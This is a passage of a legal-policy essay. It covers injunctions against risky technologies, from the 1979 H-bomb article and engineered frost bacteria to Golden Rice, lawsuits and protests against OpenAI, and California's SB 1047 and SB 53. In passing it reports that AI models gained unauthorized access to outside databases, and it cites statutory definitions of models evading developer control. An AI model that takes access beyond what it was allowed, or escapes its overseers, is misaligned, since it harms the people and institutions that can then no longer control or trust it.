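The injunction failed because it bound only the magazine and the people working for it. While the appeal was pending, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's bomb laboratory. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper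 in Berkeley, but on September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily in the same city as *The Progressive*, printed the letter. The government gave up the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue.

The order therefore delayed the article by about half a year but did not keep the information secret, and it drew far more attention to the article than a small political monthly could have done. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, thinks the opinion still provides precedent for disputes over classified information. The opinion can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

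Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2017, but both had large weapons programs and other sources. Still, Warren had feared that the article might save some country time, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. He could have been right about the danger even if his order was useless.

### Frost bacteria

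The danger in *Heckler* was that a modified organism would escape and multiply. Some bacteria that live on leaves help ice to form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered such bacteria to remove this ability, hoping that the altered strain would displace the natural one and protect crops from frost. In June 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research and set its safety rules, approved a field trial. It would have been the first NIH-approved release of a genetically engineered organism into the environment.

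Two individuals and three environmental groups, including Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends, sued. They feared the bacteria would spread beyond the test plot and disturb the surrounding ecosystem. Members of NIH's own advisory committee had also suggested that the bacteria might affect rainfall. A congressional report called releases of this kind a "low probability, high consequence risk". NIH had warned in 1976 that if a dangerous organism escaped and multiplied, stopping the experiments would not stop its spread.

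In May 1984, a week before the field trial was due to start, a district judge barred it, along with every other release that needed NIH's approval. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit treated the two parts of the order separately in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). Judge J. Skelly Wright kept the order against the Berkeley trial because NIH had barely examined the main danger, which was that the cells would spread. Its committee had eventually approved the trial by 19 votes to none, after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one. But the only written discussion of spread was one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. According to that sentence, few living cells would drift away and natural processes would limit their survival. The committee had not considered what the surviving cells might do.

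The university answered that bacteria with the same trait already existed in nature. Wright was not persuaded, because the scientists had described theirs as more genetically stable than the alternatives and better able to compete. He treated the missing assessment as the irreparable injury, without finding that the bacteria were likely to cause harm. This made the order much easier to win than if the plaintiffs had needed to show that an ecological disaster was probable.

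He lifted the wider ban because NIH could still examine each experiment properly as it came up. He told the agency to consider whether it should also study the whole program, and warned that he would support another injunction if it was as careless again.

Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but not with much of the reasoning. He thought the altered bacteria were substantially the same as organisms already living in the fields and seemed to pose no risk. He also criticized the plaintiffs for saying nothing when NIH invited comments. He wrote that it would be "a national catastrophe" if such lawsuits crippled genetic engineering through delay.

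The first sprayings took place in April 1987, nearly three years later than planned. The court order caused only part of the delay. Local residents also objected, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun to require its own permits. A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, sprayed first. The 1984 injunction had not covered experiments that companies submitted to NIH voluntarily, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld an EPA permit for a test of altered bacteria. The company caused a further delay by injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland without permission. The EPA suspended its permit after the injections became known.

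Monitors found no harmful spread from the 1987 tests. Nobody brought the altered bacteria to market, so farmers probably lost little by waiting. American biotechnology grew rapidly in the following decades, despite MacKinnon's fears. The narrow order seems the most successful in this group. It stopped one experiment, at a university that legally needed federal approval to proceed, and specified what the agency had to do before the experiment could go ahead.

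### The limit the Supreme Court set

The Supreme Court later made such orders harder to get. *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The US Department of Agriculture allowed unrestricted planting in 2005 without preparing a full environmental impact statement. Conventional and organic growers sued because they feared that bees, which carry alfalfa pollen over long distances, would spread the new gene to their crops, and that customers who didn't want the gene would stop buying them.

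A district judge agreed that the department had broken the law. He canceled its decision, which once again made it illegal to plant the crop without permission. He then issued an injunction against nearly all new planting and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it had finished the study.

The Supreme Court reversed him by 7 votes to 1. Justice Alito accepted that the growers had standing, since they would have to pay for testing and precautions even if their fields stayed clean. But he held that a plaintiff must satisfy the full usual test for an injunction, even when an agency has skipped an environmental study. He also thought the judge had blocked too much too early. The department might have allowed planting only in areas far from the growers who sued, and they could have challenged that decision if it threatened them. Since canceling the approval already kept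 the crop out of the ground, the judge didn't need a more drastic order.

Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the judge had acted reasonably. There was evidence that the gene had already spread to other alfalfa. The department also had little capacity to check whether farmers followed its conditions, and a limited permit that nobody enforces may carry much the same risk as an unlimited one.

The department finished its study and again allowed unrestricted planting in early 2011, almost four years after the judge stopped it. Researchers later found the gene in wild alfalfa along roadsides, roughly as the growers had predicted, although the harm was commercial and nowhere near catastrophic.

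*Geertson* makes *Heckler* a less useful precedent than it looks. A plaintiff can no longer expect a missing study to justify an injunction by itself. Alito preferred cancelling the government's approval, but many disputes over new technology, including most lawsuits against AI developers, involve no approval that a judge could cancel. A plaintiff who wants to stop a developer that never needed permission has to ask for an injunction.

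### Eggplant and Golden Rice

In the Philippines, the Supreme Court's procedure for environmental cases lets people ask for a writ of kalikasan ("nature") against damage that threatens residents of two or more cities or provinces. If it is scientifically uncertain whether an activity causes harm, judges must apply the precautionary principle and give the benefit of the doubt to the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

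Greenpeace, which grew out of the protests against Cannikin, sought this writ in 2012 together with Masipag, a network of Philippine farmers and scientists. They wanted to stop field trials of Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills a common pest, the fruit and shoot borer. In December 2015 the Supreme Court permanently banned the trials. It reasoned that precaution is most justified when a possible harm is uncertain, serious and irreversible. It also struck down the government's rules on modified organisms and froze new permits until the agencies had replaced those rules.

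The Court reversed itself the following July. According to Domingo's *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests*, it granted nine motions from supporters of the crop, who argued that the dispute was moot. The trials had ended and their permits had expired long before the 2015 decision, so the order against them stopped nothing. The freeze, however, had held up projects outside the lawsuit.

The next case concerned Golden Rice, which has added genes from maize and a soil bacterium. These make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. In October 2022 Masipag, Greenpeace and others challenged that permit and a new one for Bt eggplant, and the Supreme Court issued a writ in April 2023, as the Philippine Star (2023) reported. The Court of Appeals then took up the case.

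On April 17, 2024, the court revoked both permits. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, its central reasoning was that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" about the crops created potentially severe threats to people and the environment. The judges barred commercial growing until the agencies submitted proof of safety and legal compliance. Bautista reported in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* that the judges relied on the lack of "full scientific certainty".

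The German judges in the collider case had expected the person who sued to do more, including answer the opposing evidence. The Court of Appeals seems to have treated disagreement between experts as enough. Agencies can show that they followed the law and provide more tests, but they cannot provide full scientific certainty about any crop, modified or not, so a court that required it would be imposing a permanent ban.

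In its account of the appeal, the rice's developer, the state-run Philippine Rice Research Institute, cites regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States who found Golden Rice safe. Their findings are good evidence that the rice is safe to eat, but they assessed it only as food, not for its effects on Philippine fields and neighboring crops. Only the Philippine authorities had approved it for planting, and the plaintiffs were challenging those authorities' work.

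Waiting could do much more serious harm here than in the other cases. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures cited by TRT World. The court can't be blamed for a large share of these deaths, because the figures cover the whole world and governments can also provide vitamin supplements and fortified food. The rice was also far from reaching most of the children it was meant for. *From potential to progress* (2023), an article on the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favors biotechnology, put the first harvest at just over 100 tons, from 17 sites. The government aimed for a tenth of national production by 2027, which would be around two million tons, or 20,000 times as much. Even so, if the rice works as intended, each year of delay probably means that some children go blind who otherwise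 would not.

No harm from either crop has come to light. For Golden Rice, that is weak evidence of safety, because farmers grew so little of it before the ban. Unusually, the order also prevents the widespread planting that would produce better evidence, which makes it hard for the developers to satisfy a court that wants the uncertainty removed. Controlled field trials could answer some questions about cross-pollination and pests, but they could not show what happens when a whole region grows the rice for years.

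In August 2024 the Court of Appeals modified its decision, but the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported that the ban on growing both crops commercially remained. PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. The justices were still reviewing the case at the start of December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report that the Manila Bulletin (2025) described.

Both sides have continued the argument outside court. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a workshop on crop biotechnology for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops and was a party in the eggplant case, organized it with CropLife Philippines, an industry association. Judges need someone to teach them the science, but the plaintiffs would probably not accept a litigant in that role.

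The ban is fairly easy to enforce because the developers are public institutions that need permits, although seed that farmers already have is hard to recall. It has not stopped the technology, and in April 2026 the government approved another modified rice from PhilRice, this one with extra iron and zinc. Masipag called for an immediate suspension. It objected that the agencies had not fixed the weaknesses in their safety reviews, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reported.

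## The first AI cases in which extinction was argued, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, unlike the developers of the modified crops, needed no government approval to release its product. The first people to argue in American courts that AI might wipe out humanity therefore had to attach that argument to another legal claim. Some sued over personal data, defective products and a broken promise to a charity, while protesters charged with trespassing raised the danger as a defense. None of them is known to have won an order that slowed AI development, and the judges avoided ruling on how large the danger is.

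### Privacy suits that asked for a freeze

In June 2023 a group of anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in a California federal court. Their main complaint in *P.M. v. OpenAI* was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal information from millions of internet users, including children, without consent. Their lawyers, at the Clarkson Law Firm, also warned of catastrophe. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they accused the industry of putting society on a plane that more than half of surveyed AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of "crashing and killing everyone on board". They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

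The plaintiffs asked the court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and further development of them until the company met several conditions. It would have to set up an independent council to approve uses of the products before release, adopt cybersecurity safeguards and rules on accountability and transparency, and create a fund to compensate people whose data it had taken. The plaintiffs also wanted safety measures that would keep the technology from "surpassing human intelligence and harming others".

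Suing over data let the plaintiffs say they had already been harmed, but the possible remedies did not depend on whether the models were dangerous. If OpenAI took data unlawfully, a judge might order it to pay, to delete the data, or perhaps to withdraw the models trained on it. A rival that had paid for all its training data could still build an equally dangerous model. The plaintiffs in *Winter* had a similar mismatch between claim and remedy.

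The demand about human intelligence would also have been hard to turn into an order. A federal injunction must specify what the defendant has to do or stop doing. In 2023 ChatGPT beat most people at some tasks and failed at others that a child could manage, so a judge would probably have struggled to tell when OpenAI had violated such an order. No judge appears to have ruled on the proposed freeze.

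A Florida woman brought a similar suit against OpenAI in California in February 2024. The Daily Dot reported that she wanted a halt to further commercial deployment until the products followed a code of "human-like ethical principles" and OpenAI compensated her and other members of a proposed class. Her lawyers repeated the demand about surpassing human intelligence almost word for word and added a warning about "slaughterbots", autonomous weapons that select and kill human targets. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and frequent critic of AI hype, told the site that the suit raised important challenges to OpenAI's business practices, singling out its demands for transparency, accountability and control. Those demands were also the easiest for a court to order. It is unclear how the case ended.

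Clarkson had meanwhile joined Morgan & Morgan, a large personal-injury firm, in another privacy suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *Cousart v. OpenAI*. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their 204-page complaint in a two-page order on May 24, 2024. Brittain (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, that Chhabria found so many distracting allegations that he could hardly tell whether the legal claims were adequate. He objected to more than three pages on copyright in a case with no copyright claim, and to "rhetoric and policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts". He wrote that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but reminded the plaintiffs that a lawsuit is "not a town hall meeting".

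Chhabria ruled on how the lawyers had written the complaint, not on whether AI is safe or whether a court could ever hear a case about its dangers. He let the plaintiffs file a shorter version, and their lawyer, Ryan Clarkson, promised one with "the requested precision and brevity". The ruling is still a warning to anyone who adds an account of civilizational risk to an ordinary privacy claim, because the extra pages can't prove that a company misused anyone's data and may obscure the allegations that support the claim.

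### The Hawaii suit

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, centered his case on the danger of AI. In 2025 he asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction that normally lasts days or weeks. He wanted to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT and its other products in the state until it had put safety measures in place. Wagner and Sancho had tried to stop the collider in the same court 17 years earlier.

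Hunt explained his reasons in a Scientific American essay, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Before suing, he had spent two years working with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and apply the precautionary principle to AI, but the bills died early. Without such a statute, which Judge Gillmor had also found missing in the collider case, he relied on general law, accusing OpenAI of defective design, negligent design, failure to warn and public nuisance. An amended complaint also invoked the public trust doctrine, under which a state must preserve certain natural resources for its people.

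Hunt took many of his conditions from OpenAI's own statements. The company had promised 20 percent of its computing power to "superalignment", a research program on controlling AI much smarter than people, and he wanted it to restore that commitment. He also wanted it to follow the safety framework in its essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, strengthen its internal oversight, guard against people using its models to manipulate elections, and protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources.

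This was a better design than the freeze in *P.M.*, because a judge can check whether a company spends a fifth of its computing power on safety, and OpenAI would have had trouble calling its own standard absurd. But a public commitment does not automatically create a legal duty, and Hunt still had to show that OpenAI had broken a law.

In June 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that Hunt had not suffered a sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). It also argued that regulating AI is a political question, because the judge would have to balance the competing interests of society as a whole.

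Hunt answered in his essay that he was not comfortable leaving the matter to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. In court he added that states were free to regulate it, since the US Senate had removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a large budget bill, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). This argument is of limited help to him because the Senate's vote left Hawaii's legislature free to pass a law, but did not allow a judge to enact the bills of his that the legislature had let die.

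The court dismissed the case on September 17, 2025, because Hunt lacked standing, and did not reach the political question. According to midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a summary of the ruling, Hunt had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The judge relied on earlier rulings that expertise does not confer standing and that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Without the rule on expertise, any specialist could challenge any policy in their field in court, but the rule can seem perverse because it gives the people who understand a danger best no better right to sue than anyone else.

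The judge also distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change, another harm that everybody shares. Massachusetts was losing coastline, and Congress had given it a procedural right to challenge the agency's decision, while Hunt was one resident with no comparable right.

Hunt sued the developer itself but, like Wagner in the collider appeal, failed to establish an injury. The ban he wanted was also limited to Hawaii. It might have protected local jobs or cultural knowledge, which he said were at risk too, but a model capable of ending humanity would threaten Hawaii just as much if OpenAI ran it only in California.

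The judge permanently dismissed the public trust claim, because that doctrine binds states, not private companies, but let Hunt rewrite his other claims. Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for a restraining order. On October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). The outcome of that request is unclear.

### What the jury heard in *Musk v. OpenAI*

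Elon Musk's grievance was much more conventional. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, put $38 million into it in its first years, and later sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity by turning it into a business. Extinction came up when he explained why he had started the charity. He testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, because he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page worried too little about the risks. He said AI might cure every disease, but "it could also kill everyone".

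Musk's only expert on AI was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years. At a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI tried to keep him from testifying. Local News Matters reported that Russell had put the existential risk from artificial general intelligence at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. The term means AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly everything. Compounded, the risk is about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had no scientific basis for the figure and that it might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers offered no number and cited estimates by industry leaders only to show that a risk existed.

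OpenAI's objection to the number was fair, though a little uncomfortable because Altman had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone can take a danger seriously without accepting anyone's estimate of it. The point about frightened jurors may be stronger. Federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A juror with a financial stake in a case would normally have to step down, but a judge cannot find jurors without a stake in human survival.

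Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to let Russell testify, but put off deciding whether he could discuss existential risk. On April 30, before the jury came in, she ruled that he could not describe scenarios of "extinction" or "catastrophe". Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that experts worldwide considered the risk real and that "we all could die because of AI". According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she replied that it was ironic for Musk to run a company in the same field despite these risks, and that plenty of people would not want to trust him with humanity's future either.

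She added that neither point mattered to the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She accepted that there were risks and thought a federal court might one day hold a trial about them. According to Courthouse News, she also did not want the subject "exploded in this way in the courtroom for the whole world to see".

Molo's argument deserves more credit than the exchange suggests. OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, so a jury might want to know how dangerous the technology is before deciding how much of that mission they had abandoned. But the claim was for breach of a charitable trust, which depended on what the founders had promised and whether they had kept their word. Those questions are the same whether the chance of extinction is 20 percent or zero.

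The jury heard some testimony on the subject despite the ruling. Jurors had already heard Musk say that AI could kill everyone. Russell testified on May 4 that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. Jurors also heard from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, who said she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams. She testified that OpenAI and Microsoft had launched test versions of ChatGPT in India without initial approval from safety reviewers or the board. Her concern, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, was whether the company reliably followed its own procedures, so she did not need to show that the test versions were unsafe.

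The judge drew roughly this distinction, allowing witnesses to discuss safety as part of what OpenAI had promised and how it behaved, but not allowing Russell to tell the jury how AI might end the world. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) observed that even the testimony Russell was allowed to give did not address the central legal question. His expertise in AI gave him no special knowledge of what Altman and Musk agreed in 2015.

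On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. More testimony about extinction could hardly have changed that result, because the filing deadline did not depend on the risk to humanity. Musk said he would appeal and accused the judge of handing out "a free license to loot charities", in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

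### The OpenAI blockades and the necessity defense

Russell also testified in a San Francisco criminal trial that ended in June 2026, in which the defense relied on the danger of AI. The defendant belonged to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI. Its members had blocked OpenAI's doors and a road outside in September and October 2024. Stop AI announced that two of them, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, would plead necessity because "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

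On February 22, 2025, members returned, chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. Police told them they could keep protesting from the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, and the chain had to be cut off. One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in the city. A judge had issued a warrant for Kirchner after he missed a hearing in November 2025, and police arrested Reichstadter that December for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. The defendants admitted the blockade. They wanted a trial so that ordinary jurors would have to consider the threat of extinction, and they had Altman subpoenaed while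 on stage at a theater. A judge quashed the subpoena before the trial.

Necessity excuses people who break the law to prevent something worse, for example by stealing food to avoid starving. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, lists six things that defendants must prove to be more likely than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
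2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. They did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. They actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge need not put the defense to the jury unless there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find all six.

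The harms are easy to compare for someone who fears extinction, because chaining the doors of a closed office is trivial next to the death of everyone, even if that death is fairly unlikely. A locked exit could still endanger anyone inside. Kaufmyn's belief also seems sincere, and she had no part in creating the danger she feared.

An emergency and the lack of a legal alternative are much harder to show. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) reprints a California appeals court's opinion from that spring on both points. Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist, had led or supported protests in which activists entered two poultry farms and took birds they believed were suffering. The judges held that he could not plead necessity, because the danger must be imminent and an emergency is an unforeseen situation that requires immediate action. The activists had obtained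 legal opinions, hired a veterinarian, trained volunteers and timed the protests around a conference. Hsiung had complained to the authorities many times but had not filed the sworn complaint that could have led a magistrate to order a search.

The court also quoted a 1985 ruling against people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant. The earlier court wrote that history may look kindly on civil disobedience, but that people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions".

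Kaufmyn would have struggled to meet this standard. The blockade was a planned protest, and she told reporters in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Even on that timeline, a defendant has a year or more to petition, sue or lobby. Her side could reply that a loss of control might give no clear warning, so anyone who waited until it was imminent would act too late. That is a serious objection to the rule, but accepting it would let anyone who sincerely expected a disaster choose which laws to obey for years beforehand. The appeals court treats necessity as a very limited exception.

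She faced another problem, regardless of how dangerous AI is. A reasonable person would have to believe that *this act* was necessary to prevent the harm. Chaining the doors on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, could not noticeably slow the training of a model. Reichstadter defended the blockades mainly by pointing to the attention they had attracted around the world, and he had some reason to. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) notes that its reporter was the only one to attend the group's lawful press conference before the trial, whereas Kaufmyn's jail term made the news as far away as Israel. But publicity is a long way from preventing extinction, and a lack of press coverage does not count as an emergency in law.

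A jury could therefore accept Russell's estimate of the danger, even at 3 percent a year, and still convict. A larger disaster helps the defense when the harms are compared, but it does not make the danger more imminent or the blockade more effective.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, had planned to argue necessity, and Russell was allowed to testify for the defense. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument that the blockade was necessary, and *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Neither account makes clear whether the judge, Michael Begert, formally instructed the jurors that they could acquit her on grounds of necessity.

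Such evidence can also reach a jury in another way. The appeals court reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions, including one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. It reasoned that if he honestly believed the law allowed his actions, he might not have had the intent the crime requires, even though he was wrong about the law. The jury convicted Kaufmyn of the same offense, and the same appeals court hears cases from San Francisco. No report connects the two cases, and the argument might not have helped her much. It requires a belief that the blockade was legal, not just morally right, and she had said repeatedly she was willing to go to jail. The argument might help Reichstadter more, since he announced a "right of necessity" just before he locked the doors.

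CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, which also included interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Mishaan said Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

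Stop AI had already started protesting outside City Hall before Kaufmyn began her sentence on August 14. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she hoped to persuade the city's supervisors, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

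## California and New York: from a vetoed safety duty to disclosure laws

San Francisco's supervisors probably could not stop OpenAI even if Kaufmyn persuaded them. SB 53, a 2025 California law, overrides any new city or county rule on how developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, manage catastrophic risk. In 2024 the state legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general ask a judge to block a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. New York lawmakers also passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, then replaced it with disclosure rules.

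### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models retrained at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

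The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

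The bill did not define how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". It did not mention extinction, though a loss of control that killed everyone would fit the third item. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under the developer's control. A shutdown would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify their customers and be able to cut off their access.

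The bill's central rule would have barred a developer from releasing a trained model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing it, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Training would have stayed legal, so the bill would not have halted development. But the rule also covered use inside the company. A developer that wanted an unreleased model to help build its successor would apparently have had to meet the same standard, which could have restricted recursive self-improvement.

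The attorney general could have sued for damages and an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing would have risked a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation.

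The power to seek an injunction would probably have mattered more. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the same advantage over an AI developer that the county had in the hazardous-waste case. The state would have had to show only that the release probably broke the rule, not that a catastrophe was likely.

A judge would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and the bill set no numerical threshold. It did list some evidence of whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Judges can make that comparison fairly easily, but it helps little if the whole industry is careless.

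### The veto

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Legislators passed the bill overwhelmingly, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody was using the model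 in a high-risk setting. And he thought the bill was not based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he did not want to hold back their work unnecessarily.

The objection about size is partly right, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But if small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to extend the bill to them, not to exempt the large ones. Newsom accepted the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations when he signed SB 53. A rough threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, though, because a company covered by mistake only has to do unnecessary paperwork.

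Newsom's point about high-risk settings makes sense for something like hiring software, which is harmless until an employer uses it to reject people. It is much weaker for weapons or loss of control. A model that can help design a virus has that ability even if the company sells it as a homework tutor. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build such systems unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on how people use them, let alone on the systems themselves.

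The lack of evidence was a more serious problem. In 2024 no test could tell a judge how likely a model was to cause mass casualties, so a nervous attorney general might have blocked a harmless model, or a judge might have allowed a dangerous one. But evidence was lacking partly because no law required companies to collect it. By November 2026, models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026). These incidents support the bill's concern about cyberattacks but are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction.

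After the veto Wiener complained that companies building an extremely powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

### SB 53, provision by provision

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put those recommendations into a new bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

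The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

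These numbers measure how bad the event would be, not how likely it is. The law puts an accident that injures 51 people and the death of everyone in the same category of risk, so those applying it don't have to put a price on extinction, as they would under Posner's formula. But a "material" risk could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the law lets companies decide how much risk to accept.

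A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

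Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things, how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do if it does, whether they use outside evaluators and how they secure unreleased models against theft. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law also covers models the public never sees, because large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

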